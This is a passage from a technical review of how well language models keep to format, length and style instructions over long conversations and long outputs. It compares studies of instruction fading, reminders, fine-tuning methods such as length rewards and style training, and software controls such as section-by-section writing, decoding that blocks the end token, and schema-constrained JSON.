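In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed the reverse pattern, obeying the rule in six of ten tests but stating it correctly in only one. In one case, it ended its answer with a word count, as the rule required, but refused to say what the rule was. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated the rule in none of its ten tests, although it had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main study. Whether a model states a rule evidently depends on how and when it is asked, so this is an unreliable sign of whether the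 rule is affecting its answer.

### A fresh instruction that fails

An instruction can fail even when it is the last thing the model reads. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions between people and AI coding assistants. They copied a session at a chosen point, added a new request, and compared the answer with one given after filler text of the same length.

Late in one session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received four format instructions. When asked for one word or an exact piece of JSON, it gave answers as long as those it gave after filler text. When asked for a single command with "no preamble", it gave answers 13.8 times as long as after filler text. Its one-sentence answers stayed short (0.8 times the length), but their content shifted towards the subject of the session.

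All four instructions came after the session, so distance can't explain why one failed. The model could evidently use a format instruction at that point, since it followed the one-word and JSON rules. A more likely explanation is that these rules allow only one or two acceptable outputs, while "no preamble" leaves more room for the style of the earlier conversation to compete with the instruction.

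This contrast comes from one model at one point in one session. The evidence for the lengthening is stronger. The typical answer was 1.5 to 10.1 times as long as it was after filler text, across three sessions and four Claude models. But the instructions were new, so the experiment can't show whether an instruction has less effect as it gets older.

Ding and colleagues also asked personal questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, to see whether it still answered in its usual reserved manner. The change in manner often appeared early in the session and did not keep growing. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was present after one step. Newer models varied widely in a September 2026 extension, where Claude Opus 5 changed more than any earlier model with full results and GPT-6 hardly changed.

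### The decline over 50 turns

The best evidence for fading comes from longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using constraints taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". Ten of the models were open-weight, and the other, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did best overall.

| How the user gave the constraints | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to 50 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
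|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

With one constraint, the average decline is about half a percent per turn. The last row overstates drift because the model must meet one constraint at turn 1 and three at turn 50.

In another version, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't by itself prevent a model from following an instruction. The age of the instruction seems to matter, as we would expect if its influence fades.

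But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start. The model's earlier answers, written without the new rule, may be acting as examples. If that were the only cause, the model should also have done badly on the first answer after the change, but it did not.

The instruction may also have been missing from some models' input. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues removed the oldest text, which could include a rule from turn 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy still fell by 27% in a mixed version of the test, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

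Short conversations show little of this decline. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, gave two models a constraint, made a different request, and checked at the third turn whether the constraint still held. It did in all 23 trials that Sato could judge. In Zhu and Yuan's main test, average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In their small extension to 50 turns, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 100% to 95%.

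### What a correct recitation leaves open

All the recitation results are compatible with the fading view, because an instruction can lose influence without disappearing. A question such as "What were the constraints?" directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt, but nothing in a half-written paragraph about methods directs it to a budget limit stated thousands of words earlier.

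Kruthof also concedes that the restatements show what a model can retrieve on request, not how much weight a constraint had while it wrote. Xiang's experiment supports the reply too, since extra attention to an instruction already in the prompt improved adherence.

A model's ability to recite an instruction therefore rules out only the strongest version of the fading view, in which the model can no longer access the instruction. It doesn't show whether the instruction has grown weaker or a stronger influence has overcome it, and a reminder could help in either case.

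The evidence on reminders is mixed. When Zhu and Yuan restated the broken rule, the models fully recovered in about 49 of the 79 failed cases. Zhu and Yuan did not test unrelated text in place of the reminder, so part of the recovery may have had nothing to do with the rule.

Ding and colleagues did make that comparison. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 for four strict formats late in 20 sessions. It complied 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted beforehand and 90.2% after a short exchange that reminded it of its role and demonstrated a terse answer. After an exchange with the same structure about converting units, it complied 89.4% of the time. Neither exchange mentioned the required formats, so the interruption or the example of a brief answer seems to have raised compliance.

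If an instruction is still fully available, a general reminder to follow it should work as well as repeating the full text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares the two for models playing a character in conversation. Repeating the whole character description worked modestly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed strongly and moderately expressed characters separately. The general reminder worked only for the strongly expressed characters.

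### From conversations to one long answer

In a conversation, each new message can compete with the original instruction, as "Add one more component" did in DriftBench. When a model writes a 20-section report in a single answer, the only new text is its own, and Li and colleagues saw little loss of attention to the prompt within an answer. SEQUOR's rates of decline per turn therefore can't simply be converted to rates per section. The finding that models can state a rule they are breaking probably carries over better, because the whole prompt stays available during a single answer too.

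Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested single answers, though short ones. Mittal gave models a writing task with a format rule and added other work to the prompt, such as arithmetic problems. With five problems added, adherence to the format rule fell from 86–89% to 67–72% for o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Rules about the end of the answer, such as a required closing phrase, were among the worst affected, while bans on commas or particular words mostly held. Simple fading of the instruction doesn't predict that difference, because a ban also has to last until the end. But text already written without commas reinforces the ban, while nothing in that text is a cue for the closing phrase.

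When Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder, adherence rose to 93–100%. This version also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do, and the rise can't all be attributed to the reminder. Some failures may also have been misunderstandings, since a model could reasonably put the closing phrase at the end of the essay and then go on to the arithmetic.

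A more decisive experiment would use one long task and interrupt it at fixed points. Suppose a model writes a 20-section report, and after every fourth section the software inserts one of the following:

1. the original instruction, word for word
2. a general reminder to follow the instructions
3. neutral text of the same length as the instruction
4. nothing

Researchers would run each version many times and record every lapse by section. If the instruction fades, adherence should fall between insertions and recover when the inserted text repeats the instruction, but not when it is neutral. If a habit outweighs the instruction from the start, adherence should be low even in section 1, and repeating the instruction should raise it only a little. If the model can't count, repeating "250 words per section" should not help, but providing a running word count should. If lapses accumulate at a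 steady rate, adherence should be about the same in every section.

The experiment would need about 200 independent sections per version to detect a rise in adherence from 80% to 90%. That would be ten reports per version if lapses were independent, and more if they cluster within reports.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports the closest existing test, in which Qwen3-8B processed hundreds of records and numbered each one. With no inserted text, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. With an irrelevant passage before every record, it made errors in all 20 runs, so even neutral text can cause errors. In a later experiment with such passages, the model made errors in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none of 20 runs when reminded of the exact current count. The reminder also worked better than neutral text of the same length.

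That reminder supplied a number that changed at every step, so its success doesn't show that repeating a fixed rule about style or format would work. When the researchers instead repeated the task's rules before every record, the model made mistakes identifying duplicate records within 25 steps in all eight runs. Without the repeated rules, such mistakes were rare in the first 200 steps.

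## Does fine-tuning succeed where prompts fail?

Reminders, examples and better wording don't change a model's weights, so the model can still revert to patterns it learned in training. Fine-tuning can change those patterns. Training on LongWriter's long examples took a model past its 2,000-word limit but did not make it better at hitting exact length targets. Later studies test whether training can also teach that skill, and whether it reproduces a writer's style better than a prompt does.

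### Rewarding the right length

Zhang and colleagues designed a training method called LARFT (March 2026) to teach models to write to exact lengths. It rewards a model for writing the requested number of words and also has it practice counting. They applied it to four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The training set had 8,732 requests in English and Chinese, with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. They built it from existing DeepSeek-R1 answers by having another model rewrite each request to ask for the exact length of its existing answer. About 64% of the targets were 500 words or fewer, and 14% were above 1,000.

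For each request, the model writes four texts, and a program scores each one:

reward = max(0, 1 − |words written − words requested| / words requested)

With a 500-word target, texts of 400 and 600 words both score 0.8, and a text of 1,000 words or more scores 0. Training then makes texts that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In the counting practice, the model is told to count the words in texts it wrote and learns to give the correct number. This practice has the most weight at the start of training and none by the end.

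The table gives averages over the four models. The first score is LIFEBENCH's Length Score, and the second is LongWriter's more lenient score, for requests that mostly call for longer texts. IFEval tests various instructions that a program can check. Ruler and PositionID are supervised methods that add length markers or word counts to the training data.

| Training | Length Score | Score on longer texts | Error on short texts | IFEval |
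|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 69.4 | 19.3 words | 80.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.2 | 79.0 | 48.9 words | 72.7 |
| Ruler | 30.8 | 79.9 | 76.3 words | 43.6 |
| PositionID | 30.2 | 77.2 | 67.3 words | 61.5 |
| Supervised, then length reward | 62.3 | 78.5 | 11.1 words | 70.7 |
| Length reward alone | 64.1 | 89.9 | 8.7 words | 76.4 |
| LARFT | 73.6 | 92.1 | 6.7 words | 78.3 |

On LIFEBENCH, the average miss fell from 39% of the target to 22% with the reward alone and 15% with LARFT. These are large improvements for small models, and they came from fewer than 9,000 requests.

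Most of the improvement comes from the reward. The paper reports that LARFT gains an average of 20.9 points over the untuned models, and the reward alone achieves all but 4.6 of them. Those averages mix two scores with an error measured in words, so the separate results are more informative. On LIFEBENCH, counting practice accounts for 9.5 of LARFT's 27.4-point gain, about a third. On longer texts, it accounts for only 2.2 of 22.7 points.

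The benefit of counting practice also depends on how its weight changes during training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9 with the reward alone and 80.6 with LARFT, but only 73.4 when the weight on counting stayed constant. Counting practice kept the model's outputs more varied during training, which can help reinforcement learning find better answers, so some of the gain may come from this variety rather than from better counting.

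### Why correct examples made length control worse

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the Length Score by 14 points, even though every training answer had exactly the requested length. The researchers suggest two reasons. Long texts may have dominated the training, and the training data contained only correct answers, with no texts of the wrong length marked as worse.

A further reason may be that supervised training provides little signal about length. A 500-word answer has about 650 tokens, and only the end token teaches the model when to stop, while the others teach it what to write. The length reward, by contrast, depends only on the word count.

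Supervised training raised the score on longer texts by almost 10 points but, as with LongWriter, lowered the score on short ones.

After fine-tuning with LARFT, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the first token of the answer predicted the final length better than before. The model may have learned to set a suitable length before it starts writing, though the probe could also be detecting the target length in the prompt.

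The tests left out targets above 4,000 words because of the models' output limits, so they don't show whether a length reward would work for a 5,000-word report. The best evidence at that length still comes from Bai and colleagues' preference training.

### Expert judges and an author's complete works

No simple formula can score style for a reward, but a developer can train a model on a writer's books. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared models with 28 expert writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Ottessa Moshfegh and Kazuo Ishiguro.

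In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage for each of 50 authors. They received the same prompt as the human writers, with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one machine passage.

In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors. They cut each book into excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the model to write the original excerpt from its description. This gave 90 pairs.

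The judges didn't know which passages came from a model. Three of the expert writers judged each pair, but never one that included their own work. Five people from a pool of 131 members of the public also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often they preferred the model's passage.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17% | 62% |
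| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28% | 81% |
| Public, writing quality | 56% | 69% |
| Public, closeness to the author's style | 47% | 80% |

The public's judgments are less reliable than the experts'. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.07 to 0.22 among members of the public and 0.41 to 0.67 among experts.

The prompting condition included three models, while the fine-tuning condition included only one and covered fewer authors. Neither difference can explain why the experts changed their minds about quality. Prompted GPT-4o won 6 of its 50 comparisons on quality, or 12%. Even if all six wins involved authors from the fine-tuning condition, it would have won 6 of 30 comparisons for those authors, or 20%, compared with 62% after fine-tuning.

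A more serious difference is that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting. The experiment compares fine-tuning on an author's collected works with prompting on 20 excerpts, so it can't show which method makes better use of the same material. GPT-4o had also probably seen a lot of writing by and about these famous authors in pre-training, which would not be true of an ordinary person's emails.

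Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that training on 20 novels takes three to four hours. They limited fine-tuning to 30 authors, partly because of the cost of buying the books and training a model for each author. They caution that results for short passages don't extend to long texts.

### How much text training needs

An older study, *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Liu, Diddee and Ippolito, 2024), shows that the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning depends strongly on the amount of text. It used Llama-2-7B to imitate ten authors whose books are out of copyright, either by putting short excerpts in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on up to 80,000 tokens of the author's writing. A classifier then attributed each 256-token output to one of the ten authors.

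| What the model received | Outputs matched to the right author |
|---|---|
| 5 excerpts in the prompt (about 1,300 tokens) | 69% |
| 10 excerpts in the prompt (about 2,600 tokens) | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 tokens | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on 28,000 tokens | 44% |
| Fine-tuning on 56,000 tokens | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on 80,000 tokens | 88% |

Guessing would give 10%, so fine-tuning on 4,000 tokens achieved almost nothing, while a third as much text in the prompt worked fairly well. Fine-tuning overtook prompting somewhere between 28,000 and 56,000 tokens, or roughly 22,000 to 43,000 words. The model went through each training set three times, so smaller sets also meant fewer training steps. With more passes, fine-tuning might have overtaken prompting with less text.

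Zhao and colleagues' results for general answer quality with Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. This evidence favors putting the examples in the prompt when someone has only five emails to imitate, but years of blog posts may be enough for fine-tuning.

### Rewarding style in longer stories

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach style in stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words. They trained a neural network to score how likely two texts were to share an author. They then trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each to imitate one novel by Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy or Mark Twain. The network's score made up 60% of the reward, and another model's grade for the story made up 30%. The last 10% depended on reaching the required length and ending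 with "THE END".

The trained copies averaged 0.89 for style on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of four larger prompted models, GPT-oss-120B, averaged 0.52. Adding examples to its prompt raised its average only to 0.56, and examples slightly lowered the scores of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-32B.

The comparison favours the trained copies because the network that scored the results also supplied the reward. Reinforcement learning can raise that score through any feature that affects it, including vocabulary or subject matter, whether or not a reader would notice a resemblance. No human readers judged the stories. The results also don't include an untuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much of the difference came from training.

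### Adjusting probabilities instead of weights

Changing the weights matters only because it changes the probabilities of the next tokens. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to make a similar change directly, which makes it a form of decoding control. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the author's earlier writing. At each position, the software compares the model's predictions with the token that the author actually used.
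2. The software estimates how a correction at that position should affect the text the model is writing now. To do this, it runs the model ten times with random parts switched off and observes which predictions in the two texts rise and fall together.
3. It adds the resulting corrections to the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

In symbols, the change to the scores at position t is:

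Δz_t = η × Σ_s (M_ts × r_s)

Here r_s is the model's prediction error at position s of the author's text, M_ts transfers the correction to the new text, and η sets the strength of the correction.

The researchers tested this on titles for research papers, news headlines and tweets, with 50 authors for each. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the author actually wrote. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.27 with five of the author's texts in the prompt, 0.32 with fine-tuning and 0.34 with the new method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding averages were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.29. Adding more texts to the prompt did not close the gap.

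Two readers compared 50 pairs of outputs and preferred the new method to fine-tuning in 31, a margin small enough to be due to chance. The method's advantage is therefore mainly practical. It needs no separate weights for each author, and the researchers estimate that it matches fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation. That estimate appears to leave out generating the text, which requires running the model ten times for every new token, or about 65,000 times for a 5,000-word report. All the tests used very short texts, and the researchers leave long ones to future work.

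### Why training can hold what a prompt loses

A change to the weights, unlike an instruction in the prompt, directly affects the calculation of every token and is as strong in section 20 as in section 1.

Training can also change what happens after a lapse. Suppose a model lapses into its usual long sentences with probability a in any section that follows a good one, and returns to short sentences with probability b in any section that follows a lapse. Over a long text, the share of sections with long sentences approaches:

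a / (a + b)

Suppose a model writing short sentences has a 5% chance of lapsing into long ones at each new section, and a 10% chance of returning to short ones after it has lapsed. A third of the sections then end up with long sentences. If training makes short sentences the default, the model should return to them more readily. Raising the chance of return to 50% lowers the share to 9%, even if lapses are as likely to start as before.

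This reasoning applies best to a property that stays the same in every text, such as one author's style. A user may want 800 words in one request and 5,000 in the next, so the model has to learn how the number in the prompt should affect where it stops. This may be why supervised training on books worked for style, while supervised training on answers of many lengths made length control worse and training with a reward improved it.

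None of these experiments measures drift before and after training, so the argument about long texts remains untested. LongWriter-8B left out more than half of the sections in VOLTBench's 100-section task, so training for length alone evidently doesn't teach a model to follow a plan.

### What training can cost

Training for one constraint can weaken other skills. Zhang and colleagues report that LARFT lowered scores on four general tests by an average of 1.45 points and at most 2.02, but in their own results Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics fell by 8 points, from 82.5 to 74.5. The marker methods lowered scores far more. Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU fell from 61.5 to about 24, roughly what guessing would give on four-option questions.

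Training for length also didn't make models better at following instructions in general. With LARFT, the IFEval score rose by one point for Qwen2.5-7B and fell for the other three models. A developer who wants to fix sentence length, headings and word count may therefore need separate training data or a separate reward for each.

A model trained on a writer's books can learn the writer's subjects as well as the style. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*. They had a model restate each passage in plain language and trained on those restatements to find the parts of the internal state that carry content. They then suppressed those parts while training on the writer's original text.

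The table compares this method, EDITORS, with StyleTunedLM, the fine-tuning method from the 2024 study, and with a prompted GPT-4. The task was to write about user-specified content in the style of one of 30 authors. Six classifiers scored the style. Overlap is BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences the output shares with the author's texts in the training set.

| Method | Style similarity | Requested content kept | Overlap with the author's texts |
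|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StyleTunedLM | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

The prompted model covered the requested content, but in the wrong style. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the style closer but lost much of the content. EDITORS reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The fine-tuned models had only 8 billion parameters, which may explain some of the lost content. The style scores should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers built four of the six classifiers with their own method.

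Separately trained skills can be combined, but this may weaken each one. The 2024 study merged weight changes for Virginia Woolf's style with others that taught the model to follow instructions. When the two sets were weighted equally, the merged model's outputs scored 0.70 for similarity to Woolf, compared with 0.57 for instruction training alone. Models trained only for style averaged 0.95 across the ten authors, though on a different set of prompts.

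Training may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Liu, Bahja and colleagues used only 50 plots and a single prompt format, and they warn that their models may do worse when the format changes.

### The comparison these studies leave out

None of the studies above compares prompting and training on the same model and the same long task, with equal effort put into each. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used GPT-4o in both conditions, but the amounts of text differed greatly and the outputs were only short passages. The 2024 study also used one small model family, with 256-token outputs. Zhang and colleagues compared training against ordinary requests for a given length, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

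A fairer test could give two teams the same model, the same 30 good reports of 5,000 words each, and the same fixed budget of time and computation. One team would search for the best prompt and could use the reports as examples, while the other would fine-tune the model on them. Both versions would then repeatedly write reports on new subjects, and the researchers would record length, skipped sections and lapses in style by position in the text. A third version could combine the fine-tuned model with the best prompt.

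The test should also include a constraint that appears in none of the training reports, such as a ban on parentheses. If the fine-tuned model followed it less often than the original model did with a good prompt, training would have made the model more reliable at one kind of report but less responsive to new instructions.

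## What can be enforced without retraining the model

Someone who can't fine-tune a model can still improve the prompt or have software outside the model do some of the work. The software can count words, decide which section comes next, or block tokens. As the software makes more of the decisions, the result depends less on whether the model follows instructions, but the software can enforce fewer kinds of constraint.

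### Advice from the developers

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 warned that the model can follow Markdown instructions less closely over a long conversation, and advised developers to repeat the instruction every three to five user messages. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *FYI*, and Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* both quote the passage. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, doesn't include this advice.

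*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions. For its newer models, Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, including such repetitions, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Those tests don't measure whether a long text keeps to a format.

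Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends following up a request for concise answers with a short reminder near the end of a long system prompt. For very long conversations, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests putting reminders in the user's messages. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, which covers an older model, describes a "long_conversation_reminder" that Anthropic can add to the end of a user's message to help the model remember its instructions.

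None of this advice comes with adherence rates. If repetition works, that fits the view that the prompt's influence fades, but Ding and colleagues found that an unrelated exchange raised compliance almost as much as a reminder did. The advice also mostly concerns conversations, where each new message can include a reminder, which isn't possible partway through a 5,000-word report written in one answer.

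Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* and Anthropic both recommend putting a large set of documents before the instructions. With 100,000 tokens of documents, this brings the instructions 100,000 tokens closer to the start of the answer. But by the end of a 5,000-word report, about 6,500 tokens of the model's own text still separate the instructions from what it is writing.

The recommended way to control length differs by model. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models and tells developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers than its predecessors, and that lowering its reasoning effort doesn't reliably shorten them. The warning is consistent with tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 5 nearly always exceeded the word limit. These differences support the view that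 training sets a default length.

OpenAI also offers a "verbosity" setting, which makes answers shorter or longer but doesn't set a target length. OpenAI notes that the low setting gives shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. For more precise control, its guides suggest stating a limit. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that the model "adheres well to concrete length guidance", but the example is a limit of two sentences. A sample prompt in the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* asks for fewer than 400 words, which is still far shorter than a 5,000-word report.

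To control format, Anthropic recommends describing the desired result, such as "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs", instead of banning Markdown. It also suggests removing Markdown from the prompt, which can reduce the amount in the answer. This fits the evidence that models continue the patterns in their context. But a prompt that corrects one model's formatting can be wrong for the next model. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic warns that a long instruction against bullet points can make it leave out structure that the content needs.

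### Letting a program do the counting

OpenAI also recommends giving the model tools to check its work, such as tests for code. For length, the tool can be a few lines of code that count words. Xiao and colleagues used a counter that gave the model a running count while it wrote. A program can also count the words in the finished draft and send it back for revision.

Adding to a draft should bring it much closer to the requested length than rewriting it. Suppose a draft has 3,900 of the 5,000 requested words, and the model always writes 20% less than it is asked for. If it rewrites the whole report, it will produce about 4,000 words. If it keeps the draft and is asked for the missing 1,100 words, it will add 880, leaving the report 220 words short. A second round adds 176, for a total of 4,956. The model still falls short by 20% each time, but that is 20% of the missing words rather than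 of the whole report.

A word count gives the model information it may not have, unlike a request to "double-check your answer." The models in Vasileva's study gained little from checking their own work. Anthropic advises against such requests for Claude Opus 5 because it already checks its work, and the extra checks add cost without improving results.

If revising with an exact word count fixed the length where self-checking had failed, that would support the view that models miscount, but it would not show that the added words were worth reading.

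### Writing one section at a time

Software can also decide when the model moves on to the next section. Bai and colleagues used this approach in AgentWrite, the pipeline that produced LongWriter's training examples. It has two stages:

1. **Plan:** the model divides the request into paragraphs and gives each one a main point and a word budget of between 200 and 1,000 words.
2. **Write:** the software calls the model once for each paragraph. Each prompt contains the original request, the whole plan and the text so far, and ends by asking for the next paragraph in the plan. The software then joins the paragraphs.

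Bai and colleagues tested the pipeline with GPT-4o on requests for at least 2,000 words. They also tried a version in which the model wrote each paragraph without seeing the others. The table gives their length score out of 100 and a quality grade from GPT-4o.

| Method | Length, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality | Length, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
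| Paragraphs in turn | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| Paragraphs written separately | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

On the longest requests, the length score rose from 5.6, meaning a text about a third as long as requested, to 86.8, which still means a text about 21% too short or 40% too long. Overall, the grade for breadth and depth rose by 5%, while grades for coherence and clarity fell by about 2%. Some texts repeated earlier points or summarised too often.

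The large gain supports the view that training limits how much a model writes in one reply, since the model writes a length it is used to in each call. But the pipeline also repeats the instructions before every paragraph and gives the model fewer words to count, so the fading and counting views predict an improvement too. The version that writes each paragraph without the earlier text helps a little to tell these views apart. Its length scores were only slightly better, so thousands of words of earlier text in the prompt did little harm to length control, at least when the prompt repeated the budget after that text. Coherence fell by 6% in this version, so leaving out the earlier text isn't worth the small gain.

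Word budgets alone don't remove a consistent bias. If a model writes 20% too little in each of 20 sections with budgets of 250 words, the report will be 1,000 words short. Software can reduce the shortfall by dividing the remaining words equally among the remaining sections after each section is written. With the same 20% bias, the report would then be only about 100 words short. However, the later sections would be longer to make up the difference, and the last would have about 395 words, nearly twice as many as the first.

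Splitting the task also greatly reduces how much text retries must generate. Suppose each section of a 20-section report has an 80% chance of meeting a constraint, independently of the others. Only 1.2% of complete reports would pass, so a user who regenerated whole reports would need about 87 of them, or more than 1,700 sections, to get one that passed. A program that checked each section and regenerated only the failures would need about 25 sections. If retries worked this well in practice, it would support the view that small random failures compound. Vasileva found that repeated attempts tended to fail on the same prompts, so the actual reduction would probably be smaller.

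### Taking over the end token

In AgentWrite, the model still chooses every token. GLoBo, the decoding control that He and colleagues developed alongside VOLTBench, changes some of those choices. It writes the whole text in one pass, and the software needs to know the number of sections, their headings and a length for each. At every token, it applies these rules:

1. Before the last section, it sets the end token's probability to zero. It also blocks stock phrases that signal a premature ending, such as "I hope these…".
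2. It measures the length of the current section. Once the section is long enough, it waits for a full stop or a line break.
3. It then strongly raises the probability of the next section's heading.
4. If no pause comes within a grace period of, for example, 100 tokens, it raises the heading's probability anyway.
5. When the new heading appears, it resets the count for the next section.

He et al. applied this to Qwen2.5-7B without any training. The table compares it with other approaches on the 100-section task, which has an implied target of 20,000 words. Lookahead decoding considers likely later tokens when choosing the next one. The last column shows another model's grade for story quality.

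| Method | Mean words | Variation coefficient | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary decoding | 445 | 17.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lookahead decoding | 2,883 | 9.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length constraint | 4,470 | 28.7% | 85.0% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GLoBo | 15,651 | 14.0% | 86.7% |

The paper's abstract says that GLoBo increases the base model's mean length by 148% and reduces volatility by 69%, but these figures match the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with the base model, untuned Qwen, GLoBo's output was 35 times as long, and the variation coefficient fell by less than a fifth, from 17.0% to 14.0%.

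The average text was still 22% too short. This can happen because the rules encourage the next heading once a section is long enough but don't stop the model from writing it early. The software may also have moved on after 200 tokens instead of 200 words, which would give sections of about 154 words, close to the observed average of 157.

GLoBo also works without section headings, by blocking the end token until the text approaches the target length and encouraging pauses along the way. This version scored 89.9 for length on LongWriter's test, on requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words. GPT-4o with AgentWrite scored 86.8, and the GLM-4-9B model that Bai and colleagues trained on preferences scored 90.3. Planning, decoding control and training reached similar length scores, though on different models.

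These results support the view that early stopping is largely a habit. Qwen2.5-7B usually stopped after a few hundred words, but it could write far more with no change to its weights or prompt. The results provide little evidence about whether the model can count, because the software did the counting.

The quality of the extra text is less clear. In tests by Quan and colleagues, forcing longer output lowered human ratings. GLoBo's grades come mainly from another model, supported by a small human evaluation. New headings may help by giving the model something new to write about, but the version without headings also received a good quality grade (86.8).

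GLoBo slowed generation by only about 11%. The larger obstacle is that the software has to change the model's scores at every step, which developers can do with open-weight models but generally not with commercial ones. OpenAI doesn't let developers set GPT-6.2's temperature or request its token probabilities.

### Making invalid output impossible

Commercial developers offer one strong form of decoding control, mainly for JSON, a text format that lets other programs read a model's answer as labelled data. A report in JSON might be a list of sections, each with a number, a heading and some text. The programmer describes the required labels and data types in a schema.

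In grammar-constrained decoding, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next. Before each token, it uses the grammar to work out which tokens could continue a valid answer and masks the rest. After the label "heading", for example, the model has to write a colon. Inside the quotation marks that follow, it can write almost any text. The end token becomes available only after the final bracket, so every answer that finishes is valid, though a token limit can still cut an answer off halfway.

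Even with careful prompting, Claude can produce invalid syntax or leave out required fields, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. When OpenAI introduced its own structured outputs feature in August 2024, it reported that GPT-4o followed complex schemas in 100% of its tests. Training alone had reached 93%, and an older GPT-4 model had scored below 40%. The gap has probably narrowed since then. Anthropic now says that newer models can reliably match complex schemas when asked, especially with retries.

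Researchers disagree about whether this control makes the content worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. But a fixed format helped on some classification tasks. Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help it find the answer. Letting the model answer freely and then converting it to the required format avoided most of the loss.

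Kurt (2024) replied in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software. He argued that the original comparison had used different prompts for free and structured answers. When he repeated three of the reasoning tasks with better-matched prompts and a small Llama 3 model, the structured answers were slightly more accurate on all three. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also found gains of up to about 4% from constrained decoding on such tasks.

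The later results suggest that a well-designed schema need not make short reasoning answers worse. They don't establish Anthropic's broader claim in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* that the feature works "without any impact to model performance". The tasks had short answers that a program could mark right or wrong, so the results can't show whether a schema affects the prose of a long report.

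A schema could prevent a model from skipping sections in a long report. If it requires 20 fields, from "section_1" to "section_20", the model can't finish without writing all 20 labels in order. But unless the schema also sets a minimum length, the model can still leave a section empty by writing only a pair of quotation marks.

### Style is harder to check

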